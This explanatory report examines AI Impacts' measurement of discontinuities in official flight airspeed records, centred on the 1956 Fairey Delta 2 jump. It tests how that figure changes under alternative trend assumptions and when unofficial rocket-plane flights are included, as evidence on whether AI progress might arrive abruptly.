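# AI Impacts' study of flight airspeed records and sudden jumps in technological progress

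## What AI Impacts asked and how it measured a jump

Official air speed records between 1903 and 1976 jumped more than ten years ahead of their past trend only once, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020). That was in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, set a record that AI Impacts put 19 years ahead of the trend.

AI Impacts is a small nonprofit that studies how human-level artificial intelligence might arrive and what it might do to the world. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded it in 2014, according to EA Forum's *AI Impacts*. Grace, whose background is in philosophy, economics and human ecology, is its lead researcher. Its website lists questions the group would like to answer, including how fast AI will develop near human level and how much notice people will get of disruptive change. The air speed page, published on 7 February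 2020 and last updated on 23 April 2020, is a small part of the group's work on these questions.

### Why an AI group studied old technologies

In the podcast interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (Filan, 2021), Grace explained that questions about the future of AI are often too hard to answer directly, so AI Impacts keeps splitting them into smaller questions until it reaches something a researcher can look up. One of these smaller questions was whether there were decent cotton gins just before Eli Whitney's.

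AI Impacts studied air speed records to help answer whether AI will reach human-level ability through a long run of slightly better systems or in a leap. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), Grace and three co-authors wrote that advanced AI that arrived in a leap would arguably be more likely to shift power on a large scale, to come sooner than forecasters expected and to be dangerous. They also argued that the answer affects which research is worth doing. Extending present trends to predict a date makes sense if progress is steady, but otherwise it is more useful to work out how to prepare for a surprise or get warning of one. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* names two outcomes that arguably need a large leap: one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage over everybody else, and a single deployment of an AI system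 that matters more than any other. How much planning those outcomes deserve depends on how likely a leap is.

History comes in as a baseline. If technologies of all kinds often leap, it takes little extra evidence to expect AI to do the same. If they seldom do, somebody who predicts a leap in AI needs a specific reason. AI Impacts also wanted to know where leaps happen, because the reasons people give for expecting one in AI ought to hold elsewhere too. Some think, for example, that progress on a conceptual problem is more likely to be abrupt, and a collection of past cases gives some way of checking that. (The group went looking for likely leaps and did not sample technologies at random, so its collection is better suited to some of these questions than to others.)

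Grace told Filan that the historical work applies mainly to the period before AI systems can do much to improve AI. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research, and the better AI that results speeds it up again. Grace thought this would be strange enough that the rarity of leaps in other technologies was not sufficient reason to dismiss it. But an explosion could start abruptly only if AI's usefulness for AI research had very suddenly gone from poor to good, and past technologies might offer a baseline for that kind of jump.

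### Turning a record into years

AI Impacts calls a sudden jump a discontinuity, meaning progress that arrives well ahead of the past trend. It measures the jump's size by taking the number of years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate and subtracting the years that actually passed. Using years makes it convenient to compare technologies that have no other unit in common, such as aeroplanes and superconductors.

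Various people worked on the cases from 2015 or earlier until 2019, and their methods sometimes differed. In 2019 the group tried to make the calculations more uniform. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as of that December.

To look for jumps in a technology's progress, AI Impacts first had to choose a metric. Progress in cotton gins, for example, could be measured by the pounds of cotton one worker gins in a day or by the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the two may not jump together. The researchers wanted metrics with usable data and avoided any that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. The aircraft speed record is a more meaningful metric because pilots and governments competed for it and an international body ratified the results.

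Next, researchers collect the best figure they are confident of at each date. If a machine of 1909 managed somewhere between 10 and 12 units, they enter 10. If an improvement came at some unknown time between 2010 and 2015, they enter it at 2015. Both choices are cautious, but they have different effects. The late date makes the jump look smaller, because more time has passed since the previous record, while the low figure makes the next record look like a bigger step. AI Impacts said it might note the higher figure where that would change the result for the next record. The data just before a suspected jump matter most and are often the hardest to find. Grace told Filan that some apparent jumps disappear once researchers learn that something almost as good already existed but had not been recorded.

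AI Impacts then judged whether the trend was linear, adding the same amount every year, or exponential, adding the same percentage. It used a different curve only when the data very clearly followed one. It generally treated trends that did not bend upward as linear, and leaned towards exponential in doubtful cases.

Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity can depend on the curve chosen for the past trend. Using its usual linear or exponential assumptions, AI Impacts counted eleven jumps of ten years or more in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. The same data showed no jump of more than ten years when compared with a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line.

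Because the pace of progress changes, AI Impacts had to decide how far back "the past trend" went. If a series were flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterwards, the group would compare a 1992 record with the trend since 1967 rather than with the whole century. It reconsidered where the trend should start at every data point, but needed two fast gains in a row to conclude that progress had sped up for good, so a new trend generally began at the third point. This method measures a first breakthrough against the old, slow trend, and later records at the new pace soon stop looking unusual.

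After choosing where the trend started, AI Impacts calculated the past rate of progress as the average yearly gain between the trend's first and last points before the new record. It did not fit a line through all the points, so the choice of the first point can greatly affect the rate, while records in the middle have no direct effect.

The last step is to divide the new gain by that rate and subtract the years since the previous record:

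$$\text{discontinuity} = \frac{\text{new record} - \text{previous record}}{\text{past rate of progress}} - \text{years since previous record}$$

In AI Impacts' example, the last record is 600 units and the trend has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new development reaches 800 units. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the previous rate. Five years of that progress were expected, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

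The exponential version does the same calculation with percentage growth. Suppose the trend had been growing by a third of one percent a year, which at 600 units is also a gain of two. The climb to 800 would then take about 86 years, and the discontinuity would be about 81 years. The difference between the two versions is modest here because the jump is only a third of the starting value, but it grows quickly when a new record is several times the old one.

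AI Impacts points out that, because it subtracts the elapsed time, a large gain after a long pause may not count as a discontinuity. Suppose the 600-unit record stood for a hundred years and somebody then reached 800. The gain is still worth 100 years of progress, but 100 years have passed, so the discontinuity is zero. Anyone extending the old trend line would have expected 800 units at that date. People who lived through the pause might well have given up on progress and found the new record astonishing, but the calculation doesn't include their surprise. The air speed list contains a similar but much shorter pause, as nobody set an official record between April 1939 and November 1945.

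Grace conceded to Filan that the definition leaves some vagueness about what counts as progress "in one go". A list of records is easier to handle than most data because each new record can serve as one step. AI Impacts required at least two earlier points to call anything a discontinuity, and it excluded the first move from zero to something, which would count as infinitely many years of progress by this measure. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 therefore could not qualify.

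AI Impacts reported only discontinuities of at least 10 years. It called those between 10 and 100 years moderate and those of 100 years or more large, which puts the Fairey Delta 2 near the bottom of the moderate range.

When a trend has few or scattered data points, any line through them is a guess, and a new point can land decades ahead of the line without being very surprising. So in addition to measuring the size of each discontinuity, AI Impacts had a researcher judge individually whether it was a clear departure from a well-established trend. AI Impacts called the discontinuities that met this test "robust".

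Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes these verdicts as her own judgement. For example, the tallest structures had grown from five metres to thirteen over some seven thousand years before the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres, which Grace counted as a robust discontinuity. The next pyramid, at Meidum, was also a large discontinuity by the arithmetic, but she did not count it as robust because after Djoser it was no longer clear what the trend should have been. Grace also wrote that much of the project's data was somewhat unreliable, and that she expected more work to change many details but not the broad outline.

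### The air speed data

The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI) sets the rules for official air speed records and ratifies the results. Eight countries founded it in Paris in October 1905, partly to maintain official records of human flight, according to FAI (2025). Many speed records exist at once because FAI divides them by aircraft type, weight, engine type and course flown. The current code for aeroplanes from FAI (2024) includes an absolute speed record and narrower ones, such as speed over a course of 3 or 15 kilometres.

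AI Impacts copied its data from Wikipedia's list of flight airspeed records, consulted on 25 May 2019, rather than compiling it from FAI's files. It kept only the official records and stated that it had not verified the figures. AI Impacts understood the list to give the fastest speeds across all classes of crewed aircraft able to take off under their own power, but added that Wikipedia did not explain this well, so the criteria for inclusion are partly AI Impacts' interpretation.

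The data start in 1903, but FAI did not exist until 1905, so the first speed cannot have been an official record when the Wrights flew. This probably matters little. The first point of a trend helps set the past rate, but speeds in the first few years were so low compared with those of the 1950s that swapping one early flight for another would barely change the average.

The requirement that an aircraft take off under its own power matters more. It excludes the American rocket planes that larger aircraft released in flight, some of which flew far faster than the official record holders of their day. FAI's present rules also treat air launches differently, with a separate record for the altitude an aeroplane gains after launch from a carrier aircraft. Counting only official records excludes other flights, including the secret ones of the Second World War, whose speeds FAI never ratified even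 when the aircraft had taken off from a runway.

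## The 1956 Fairey Delta 2 record and the 19-year figure

The Fairey Delta 2 took off from an ordinary runway and flew past official observers, so its speed qualified for the list AI Impacts used. On 10 March 1956 its pilot, Peter Twiss, raised the record from 822 to 1,132 mph, more than twice the increase of any earlier record.

### The flight

In the late 1940s Britain was far behind in supersonic aircraft design, according to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*, and the Ministry of Supply asked for a research aircraft to study flight near and above the speed of sound. Fairey, a company known mostly for naval aircraft, built two. Each had a single seat, a triangular "delta" wing and a Rolls-Royce Avon jet engine with an afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust for more thrust. The nose and cockpit hinged down ten degrees so the pilot could see the runway.

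The ministry had wanted research data, but Twiss realised during early test flights that the aircraft could pass 1,000 mph and proposed a record attempt. A newsreel commentary written five days after the flight, Learning on Screen's *1132 Miles per hour* (1956), gave the aims as making a British aircraft the first past 1,000 mph in official flight and taking the record back from the Americans. Fairey prepared in secret because it feared that American rivals would reach 1,000 mph first, according to Guinness World Records' *1956*. Secrecy was difficult because the test flights produced sonic booms over southern England, and one market gardener threatened to sue over his greenhouses. The ministry lent Fairey the aircraft but offered no money and charged it for the use of government equipment. Rolls-Royce warned that the engine would break up at such speeds.

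Twiss succeeded on the eighth attempt. He flew a nine-mile course between Chichester and Ford, near the south coast, at 38,000 feet. He made one run at 1,117 mph and another at 1,147 mph, and the record is the average of the two. FlightGlobal's obituary of Twiss described his flight as one of the largest jumps in the world speed record. He held the record for 21 months, until an American F-101A Voodoo reached 1,207.6 mph in December 1957.

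### How 310 mph became 19 years

AI Impacts measured the past trend from the Wright brothers' first flight in December 1903, which it entered at 6.82 mph, to the last record before Twiss's. That was 822.1 mph, which Horace Hanes of the US Air Force set in an F-100C Super Sabre in August 1955. The two dates are 51.68 years apart, so the past rate of progress is

$$\frac{822.1 - 6.82}{51.68} \approx 15.8 \text{ mph a year}$$

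Twiss added 309.9 mph. At the past rate that would have taken 19.6 years, and 0.56 years had actually gone by since Hanes's flight:

$$\frac{1132 - 822.1}{15.8} - 0.56 \approx 19 \text{ years}$$

A straight line drawn in 1955 through the first and last of those points would have reached 1,132 mph in about the spring of 1975.

AI Impacts classed this moderate discontinuity as robust, and its researcher judged that the flight looked intuitively like an impressive jump. The other records on the list support that judgement. By the same arithmetic, the next largest jump before 1956 was the first official record after the Second World War, when a Gloster Meteor reached 606.4 mph in November 1945. That was a gain of 137 mph, or ten and a half years' progress, but six and a half years had passed since the previous record, so the Meteor was only about 4 years ahead of the trend, compared with 19 for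 the Fairey Delta 2.

Guinness World Records gives practically the same speeds for Hanes and Twiss as AI Impacts does, and FAI's *Peter Twiss (GBR)* lists the 1956 flight at 1,822 km/h (1,132 mph). Any serious doubt about the 19-year figure therefore concerns the trend rather than the speeds.

It is also unclear how much of the jump was due to the Fairey Delta 2 in particular. If the ministry had refused to lend the aircraft and the Americans had still flown the Voodoo when they did, the record would have gone straight from 822 to 1,207.6 mph, and the formula would have given a discontinuity of about 22 years in 1957. This is speculative, because the Americans may have timed their attempt in response to Twiss's. But it suggests that by the mid-1950s the best new jets could fly much faster than the official record, and that someone was going to produce a large jump by attempting to break it.

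### A straight line or a curve

AI Impacts treated the record's past trend as linear. The jump almost disappears if the trend is treated as exponential instead. Except where stated, the alternative figures from here on were not published by AI Impacts but come from putting other assumptions into its formula. The record rose from 6.82 to 822.1 mph in 51.68 years, or about 9.7 percent a year. At that pace, Twiss's 38 percent gain would take three and a half years, which leaves a discontinuity of about 3 years.

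In a wider table of its cases, AI Impacts allowed for the possibility that the speed record grew exponentially. It gave that trend a weight of 10 percent and a linear trend 90 percent, which reduces the discontinuity to 17.5 years.

A weight of 10 percent looks about right, or even generous, for an exponential that starts in 1903. In October 1929, the midpoint of the period, the actual record was 358 mph, while the straight line gives 414 mph and the exponential gives 75 mph. Percentage growth was very fast for the first ten years or so, when aircraft were so slow that any improvement was a large fraction of their speed, and much slower afterwards. An exponential drawn from 1903 to 1955 averages the two periods, so it greatly overstates the growth people could have expected in 1955.

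Twiss raised the record by 310 mph, or 38 percent, and it isn't obvious that the absolute gain is the better measure of progress. In July 1910 the French pilot Léon Morane raised the record from 48 to 66 mph, a gain of 37 percent in less than three months. Because that was only 18 mph, it put him just two and a half years ahead of the linear trend. The Fairey flight was exceptional if each additional mile per hour counts as the same amount of progress at every speed, an assumption that can't be tested with the data.

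The choice of curve also matters less when the trend starts later. An exponential trend starting from the first postwar record in 1945 grows by about 3 percent a year and puts Twiss's record 9.7 years ahead of the trend, just short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. A linear trend from the same date puts it 13.5 years ahead.

### Where the trend starts

The 1903 starting figure of 6.82 mph is the Wright Flyer's speed over the ground, not its airspeed, and it was not an official record. The Flyer covered about 120 feet in 12 seconds against a gusty wind. The Wrights put its speed through the air at about 31 mph.

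Neither problem changes the result much. Replacing 6.82 mph with 31 mph raises the discontinuity slightly, to 19.7 years, because a higher starting speed means slower progress afterwards. Starting with the first official record, Alberto Santos-Dumont's 25.65 mph in November 1906, lowers it to 18.4 years.

Moving the start by decades has a much bigger effect, as these straight-line calculations show:

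| Start of the trend | Record at that date (mph) | Past rate (mph a year) | Discontinuity in 1956 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1903 | 6.82 | 15.8 | 19.1 |
| November 1906 | 25.65 | 16.3 | 18.4 |
| February 1920 | 171.0 | 18.3 | 16.4 |
| November 1945 | 606.4 | 22.0 | 13.5 |
| November 1952 | 698.5 | 44.9 | 6.3 |

The discontinuity gets smaller with each later starting record because progress in miles per hour was gradually speeding up. It would fall below ten years only if the past rate were above 29 mph a year, and no starting record before November 1952 gives a rate that high.

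November 1952 is a doubtful starting point for the trend. Nobody had set a record since September 1948, and the November 1952 record was only 28 mph faster than the last. Pilots then broke the record five times between July and October 1953. A trend that starts in November 1952 therefore leaves out the slow years before it but includes all five of the 1953 records. Starting one record earlier, in September 1948, lowers the rate to about 22 mph a year and brings the discontinuity back up to 13.6 years.

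There was good reason in 1955 to be careful about treating the fast gains of 1953 as a new trend, even though AI Impacts' own rule allows one after two fast gains in a row and 1953 had more than that. Speed records had always come in bursts. Four records in 1923 raised the speed from 224 to 267 mph, but the next four years added only 31 mph, so it would have been wrong to treat 1923 as the start of a new era. The short trend also mixes two kinds of flight, since records had only just moved to high altitude in 1955.

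The case for starting in 1945 is better because jets set every official record from that year on, and a forecaster in 1955 could reasonably have ignored prewar propeller aircraft. Thirteen or fourteen years is therefore a more cautious estimate than 19. It is still a moderate discontinuity, more than three times the size of any earlier jump on AI Impacts' own trend.

### How much progress sped up

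AI Impacts also reported that average growth in the record rose from 16 to 129 mph a year around the time of the Fairey Delta 2. This claim is separate from the 19-year figure. After a jump, a record may stay flat until the old trend catches up, which means only that some progress came earlier. If the record instead keeps rising quickly, the trend itself has changed.

The speed record kept climbing, but 129 mph a year overstates how fast. AI Impacts calculated that rate from Hanes's record of August 1955 to May 1965, when the record reached 2,070.1 mph. That period includes Twiss's jump, which makes up a quarter of the total gain. After the Fairey flight, the record rose by 938 mph in a little over nine years, or 103 mph a year. The earlier rate of 16 mph a year is also an average, taken over half a century, and the rate in the last ten years of that period was 22 mph a year. AI Impacts'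 figures imply that the rate increased eightfold, but it increased nearly fivefold from the decade before the jump to the nine years after it.

Five times is still a dramatic change, and the later records also suggest one. If the old trend had continued, nobody would have beaten Twiss before the mid-1970s, but pilots from the United States, France and the Soviet Union set seven more records between December 1957 and July 1962. The largest increase came in May 1958, when an American YF-104A Starfighter raised the record by 196 mph, five months after the Voodoo's record.

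The average growth rate also depends on the end date. AI Impacts ended the fast period in 1965, after a steep rise in the record. If it had continued to the last record on its list, in 1976, the average from the Fairey flight onwards would have been 52 mph a year. Growth did speed up, but only for about nine years.

### The YF-12A and the second jump

Robert Stephens, not Twiss, made the largest gain on the list in miles per hour. He flew a Lockheed YF-12A, an American jet, at 3,331.5 km/h (2,070 mph) on 1 May 1965, according to FAI's *R.L. Stephens (USA)*. That was 404 mph faster than the Soviet record of 1962.

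AI Impacts started a new trend at the Fairey flight, so it did not count the YF-12A's 1965 record as a discontinuity. The past rate in the new trend is 84 mph a year, which puts the YF-12A only 2 years ahead. Without the new trend, the past rate would still be an average going back to the Wright brothers, about 28 mph a year. The YF-12A's gain of 404 mph would then equal 14.3 years of progress. Only 2.8 years had passed, so the record would be about 11 years ahead, and AI Impacts would have had to report two discontinuities in air speed.

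Restarting the trend for the 1965 record was sensible, because the record had been rising quickly for nine years and nobody predicting the next one would have given much weight to 1903. The same reasoning applies less strongly to 1956, when jets had held the record for ten years. Restarting the trend in both 1945 and 1956 gives jumps of about 13.5 years for the Fairey Delta 2 and 2 years for the YF-12A, while never restarting it gives 19 and 11. AI Impacts restarted it only once, after the Fairey flight, which gives the Fairey Delta 2 its highest figure and the YF-12A one of its lowest.

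That is defensible, because growth after 1945 was only about 1.7 times the prewar rate, while growth after 1956 was several times faster than anything before. But the claim that air speed jumped only once in 73 years depends on a judgement about when a new trend began.

### The SR-71 and fifty years without a new record

The last record on AI Impacts' list is 2,193.2 mph, which Eldon Joersz and George Morgan set on 28 July 1976 in an SR-71 Blackbird, an American reconnaissance jet. They beat the previous record, set eleven years earlier, by 123 mph. That is a gain of about 11 mph a year, slower than the average before 1956. On the trend from the Fairey flight to 1965, a gain of that size would have taken just over a year, so the record came about ten years behind the trend.

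Even this probably makes progress look more recent than it was. The YF-12A was one of the SR-71's predecessors, and FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)* lists the same engine model for the 1976 record that FAI lists for the 1965 one. Rhodes (2011) recounts in *Absolute Blackbirds* that the US Air Force wanted a notable flight to mark the country's bicentennial, and looked for records that the SR-71 could break on something like a normal training flight. Joersz and Morgan broke the record even though one engine cut out during the second timed run. Rhodes reports that several SR-71 pilots flew faster than the official speed outside approved attempts.

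Joersz told Rhodes that after 1976 the emphasis in aerospace moved from speed and altitude to manoeuvrability and stealth. He is hardly a neutral source, because he later worked for Lockheed Martin, which published the magazine that ran the interview, but his account fits the numbers. The official record depends on whether anyone wants to break it as well as on what engineers can build. Fairey's trouble getting permission shows that governments were not always keen on record attempts even in the 1950s.

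Joersz's SR-71 record still stands. FAI filed the flight under two records. It has retired the entry for jet-powered landplanes because it changed its rules, and the entries for Twiss and Stephens have the same status. The other entry is for absolute speed, and This Day in Aviation's *28 July 1976* reproduces it with the status "current record". FAI's *40 Years Ago Today* (2016) confirmed that nobody had beaten Joersz by then, and National Security Journal described the speed as unmatched by any crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines as of 2026.

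The SR-71 last flew in October 1999. D'Urso and Cenciotti (September 2026) wrote in *Is An SR-71 Blackbird Returning to Flight 27 Years Later?* that NASA had moved one from outdoor display into a hangar for inspection. They also cited people familiar with the matter, who said the agency had been exploring whether the aircraft could fly again. NASA would not comment, though its administrator said NASA was getting back to flying "high and fast".

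If nobody breaks the SR-71's record first, the old trend, extended from August 1955 at 15.8 mph a year, will reach it in about 2042.

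## Jets, rocket planes and the flights that were not counted

In September 1956, six months after Peter Twiss's record, a US Air Force pilot flew a Bell X-2 rocket plane at 2,094 mph, about 100 mph short of the record the SR-71 set twenty years later. The flight isn't in the data AI Impacts used, because a bomber carried the X-2 into the air and FAI never ratified its speed.

The list that AI Impacts copied also shows some unofficial flights, in grey. Adding these flights and speeds published by NASA changes the dates and sizes of the jumps in air speed. As before, the alternative figures are not AI Impacts' own, and they keep the past trend as one straight line from December 1903.

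### Secret flights in the Second World War

The official record stood at 469 mph from April 1939 until November 1945, although the German test pilot Heini Dittmar flew a small rocket-powered aircraft, the Messerschmitt Me 163A, at 624 mph in October 1941. The record had been rising by 13.1 mph a year since 1903, so his gain of 154 mph equalled 11.8 years of progress at that rate. It came 2.4 years after the 469 mph record, which puts the Me 163A about 9 years ahead of the trend, just under the ten-year threshold.

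The Gloster Meteor, the first jet to hold the official record, flew at 606 mph, slower than Dittmar. Its record was about 4 years ahead of the trend, but if Dittmar's flight counts, the Meteor set no record, and nobody officially beat his speed until August 1947. Either way, the change from propellers to jets and rockets produced no jump of ten years or more during the war.

Dittmar also reached 702 mph in July 1944, in a later Me 163, but in a dive. Gravity adds speed in a dive, so the figure is weaker evidence of what the aircraft could do, and the details of this dive are unknown. The flight would be only 2 years ahead of the trend, but counting it as a record makes a large difference to the next jump.

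### The Bell X-1 and the speed of sound

Sound travels at roughly 741 mph in freezing air at sea level (Hunley 1999, *Toward Mach 2*). Engineers give high speeds as Mach numbers, multiples of the speed of sound in the surrounding air. In the early 1940s, fighters approached Mach 1 in dives, and shock waves formed around them. Some broke apart, and others could not pull out before they hit the ground. Wind tunnels gave poor data between about Mach 0.8 and 1.2, so the American services and the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, agreed to build research aircraft strong enough to fly at those speeds.

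One of these was the rocket-powered Bell X-1, which a bomber released at altitude. On 14 October 1947 Chuck Yeager flew it at Mach 1.06, the first supersonic level flight by a crewed aeroplane. This was barely a jump in speed, because the official record was already 651 mph. Accounts put Yeager's speed at 670 or 700 mph, which was between 1 and 3 years ahead of the trend.

Three weeks later he reached 891 mph. That was 14.5 years ahead of the trend if his October speed was 670 mph, or about 12 years ahead if it was 700 mph. If Dittmar's poorly documented 702 mph dive counts as the previous best, the jump is only about 8 years. The X-1 is therefore a moderate discontinuity only if that dive is excluded.

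### Rocket planes pass 1,132 mph

The Douglas Skyrocket, another research aircraft, shows how much the launch method mattered. Its early flights used only a jet engine and took off from a dry lake bed, which limited its altitude and speed, according to NASA's *D-558-II Skyrocket*. In 1950 Douglas replaced the jet in one of the three Skyrockets with a rocket engine, and a bomber began dropping the plane from about 30,000 feet, so it didn't have to burn fuel climbing to that height. A rocket also carries its own oxygen, so it can produce thrust where the air is too thin for a jet.

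Douglas's test pilot Bill Bridgeman flew this Skyrocket at Mach 1.85 in June 1951 and Mach 1.88 on 7 August. This Day in Aviation's *7 August 1951* gives the August speed as 1,245 mph, while a 1953 Associated Press report reprinted on the same site put his record at 1,238 mph. Both speeds are more than 100 mph faster than the Fairey Delta 2 flew four and a half years later.

Scott Crossfield became the first person to reach Mach 2 on 20 November 1953, in the Skyrocket's most famous flight. NACA usually left record-setting to others, but its director agreed to an attempt. The team chilled the alcohol fuel so that more would fit in the tank, waxed the fuselage to reduce drag and planned a slight dive at the end of the climb. Crossfield reached 1,291 mph, which was only 53 mph faster than the Associated Press figure for Bridgeman and slightly behind the trend.

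Yeager beat him by more than 300 mph on 12 December, in the X-1A, a longer version of the X-1 that held more fuel. NASA gives his speed as 1,612 mph, and the Air Force Historical Foundation's *December 12, 1953* gives 1,650 mph. The jump was equal to about 12 years of progress using the lower figure and 14 using the higher.

The X-2 later flew much faster, but too late to affect the comparison with Twiss. Its first powered flight, in November 1955, reached only Mach 0.95, and it first flew faster than sound on 25 April 1956, according to NASA's *Bell X-2 Starbuster* (2003). Frank Everest flew it at Mach 2.53 in May and Mach 2.87 in July, and Milburn Apt reached 2,094 mph in September.

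The table treats Bridgeman's two 1951 flights as one step and leaves out wartime dives and dives in the X-1. It uses the lower published speeds for the Skyrocket and X-1A.

| Flight | Speed (mph) | Previous best (mph) | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Me 163A, October 1941 | 624 | 469 | 9.4 |
| X-1, November 1947 | 891 | 670 | 14.5 |
| Skyrocket, August 1951 | 1,238 | 891 | 13.5 |
| Skyrocket, November 1953 | 1,291 | 1,238 | −0.2 |
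| X-1A, December 1953 | 1,612 | 1,291 | 12.4 |
| X-2, July 1956 | about 1,900 | about 1,670 | 7.1 |
| X-2, September 1956 | 2,094 | about 1,900 | 5.2 |

On this list, air speed jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend three times, each time by less than 19 years. Other reasonable choices could reduce these three moderate discontinuities to one or none. Yeager also reached Mach 1.45, or about 957 mph, in an X-1 dive in March 1948. If that dive and Dittmar's are counted, only the X-1A is more than ten years ahead, with the Skyrocket just below ten. AI Impacts could also reasonably have started a new trend after the fast gains of 1947 and 1951. Measured from the X-1's flight of November 1947, the X-1A was only about 5 years ahead.

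The Fairey Delta 2 does not set a record under any of these choices, because the X-1A had flown about 480 mph faster more than two years earlier. No official record from 1948 onwards would still count as a record. The YF-12A reached 2,070 mph in 1965, which was slower than the X-2 had flown. The SR-71 beat the X-2 in 1976, but by then Pete Knight had flown another air-launched rocket plane, the X-15, at 4,519 mph.

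### From ground level to 40,000 feet

Pilots set every official speed record before August 1955 very close to the ground, so that observers could measure their speed. This Day in Aviation's *20 August 1955* explains that flying so low was becoming too dangerous as aircraft got faster. Horace Hanes set the first high-altitude record that day, flying an F-100C at 40,000 feet. FAI's *H.A. Hanes (USA)* lists it as a speed over a straight course of 15 to 25 kilometres. FAI must have accepted measurement at that height by then, seven months before Twiss's flight.

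Flying low had held the official record down because drag is greater in dense air. Drag also rises steeply as an aircraft approaches Mach 1. Jets raised the record from 606 mph in 1945 to 755 mph in 1953, roughly the speed of sound near the ground. Pilots set four of the five 1953 records at the Salton Sea in California or near Tripoli in Libya. Warm air helps because sound travels faster in it, so the steep rise in drag comes at a higher speed.

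At 40,000 feet the air is about a quarter as dense as at sea level. Jet engines produce less thrust there, but for fighters of the 1950s the reduction in drag mattered more. The air is also much colder, so Mach 1 is a lower speed. Hanes's 822 mph was Mach 1.246, which implies a speed of sound of about 660 mph. At that speed of sound, Twiss's record was about Mach 1.7.

AI Impacts' trend before the Fairey flight consists of fifty years of flights near the ground and a single flight at high altitude, by Hanes. His record was less than 3 years ahead of that trend. Without his flight, Twiss would have been the first to set a record at altitude, and the Fairey Delta 2 would have been about 23 years ahead. The new way of measuring speed let both aircraft set records in thin air, and the second was much faster.

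### How much of the jump was new

The F-100C could fly faster than the official record of 822 mph that Hanes set in it. This Day in Aviation gives its maximum speed as 870 mph at 35,000 feet. If 870 mph is used as the last point before Twiss's 1956 record, the jump shrinks from 19 years to about 15, so about a fifth of it was speed the F-100C could already reach.

That still leaves a moderate discontinuity, but the trend before 1955 has the same problem. It reflects how fast jets could fly near the ground, and for much of the postwar decade they could probably fly faster higher up. Each year's fastest level flight by a jet at any altitude would be a better measure of capability. It would probably show a steadier climb through the early 1950s and a smaller jump in 1956, but estimating how much smaller would require those speeds.

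The official list also lagged behind jets after the Fairey flight. By about July 1956 the American YF-104A, in its fighter configuration, was reaching Mach 2.2 or 2.3, roughly 1,450 to 1,520 mph. It did not take the official record until May 1958, and then at only 1,404 mph, so for nearly two years the list understated what a jet from an ordinary runway could do. This makes it hard to treat the date of an official record as the date when the speed became possible, though it doesn't establish that another jet had passed 1,132 mph before Twiss did.

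Crewed aircraft had already flown as fast as Twiss, but his speed was probably a substantial advance for jets that could take off by themselves. That was arguably more useful than a new record for crewed aircraft overall, because rocket planes could hold their top speeds only briefly. The engines of air-launched rocket planes ran for only a minute or two per flight, while Twiss flew a nine-mile course twice in succession, taking about 29 seconds each time at 1,132 mph.

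The rocket planes were also barely controllable at their limits. The X-1A began to roll as Yeager reached top speed, then tumbled and knocked him unconscious. He regained consciousness at about 29,000 feet in an inverted spin and landed, according to NASA's *Second Generation X-1*. The Air Force did not attempt high Mach numbers in that aircraft again. Apt passed Mach 3 in the X-2, then turned sharply back towards base. The aircraft went out of control, and he died when the escape capsule hit the ground. Explosions had already destroyed four other rocket planes. Investigators eventually traced the explosions to treated leather gaskets that could explode in contact with liquid oxygen.

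### Why AI Impacts might prefer official records

Official records have the advantage of having been checked. Published figures for Hanes's official record differ by less than 0.2 mph. FAI's is equivalent to 822.27 mph, and Air Force Historical Foundation's *August 20, 1955* gives 822.135 mph. Figures for Yeager's unofficial flight in the X-1A differ by 38 mph. *U.S. SKYROCKET'S SPEED RECORD* (1951), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported that in August 1951 the US Navy refused to give the Skyrocket's top speed on its latest flight, saying only that it had exceeded 1,000 mph.

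The rocket planes' speeds were poorly measured, but even the lowest estimates for Bridgeman and Yeager are far above the Fairey Delta 2's 1,132 mph. No plausible error would make the Fairey Delta 2 the fastest, so poor measurement is not a strong reason to ignore the rocket planes in this case.

Secrecy is a better reason for leaving out some flights. AI Impacts studies jumps partly to learn how often progress surprises people, and outsiders could not have included Dittmar's secret wartime speeds in a forecast. This reason applies much less to the later rocket planes. The Associated Press had reported Bridgeman's 1,238 mph by 1953, so anyone following aviation in 1955 could have known that Bridgeman had already flown faster than Twiss soon would.

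The strongest reason for requiring aircraft to take off unaided is that it limits the comparison to one kind of machine. If a bomber may carry an aircraft to 30,000 feet, it is hard to say why a booster rocket should not carry a spacecraft much higher, and spacecraft would soon hold the speed record. Somebody who wants to know how fast practical aeroplanes improved has good reason to exclude assisted launches.

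AI Impacts made the opposite choice in *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022), written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger, which counts heights that people reached by any means. Its data run from Inca mountaineers through balloons and aircraft to Apollo 8, which carried three astronauts around the Moon. Air-launched rocket planes set six of its records between 1951 and 1961, raising the greatest height from 24 to 51 kilometres. Heninger relied on NASA fact sheets for these flights and did not require FAI ratification.

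The largest jump came just after the rocket planes, when Yuri Gagarin reached 327 kilometres in April 1961. AI Impacts put his flight 23 years ahead of the exponential trend set by rocket planes, though it was only 5 years ahead when measured against the X-15's recent progress alone. Heninger chose the longer trend because the X-15 had set just two altitude records, one of them only two weeks before Gagarin's flight. He wrote that he worried most about missing records from the rocket-plane period, because they could change the size of the jump.

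The X-2's climb to 126,200 feet on 7 September 1956 counts as a record in the altitude study, but the 2,094 mph it reached twenty days later does not count in the speed study. These treatments are consistent because the two pages cover different questions. But if the speed page had tracked the fastest any person had flown in an aircraft, its only discontinuity would have disappeared.

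## What the case adds to the debate about sudden progress in AI

AI Impacts examined 38 trends, including air speed, in about 21 areas of technology. It found a discontinuity of at least ten years in 20 of the trends and one of at least a century in 15. Without the Fairey Delta 2's jump in air speed, the number of trends with a discontinuity of at least ten years would fall from 20 to 19, and their share from 53 to 50 percent.

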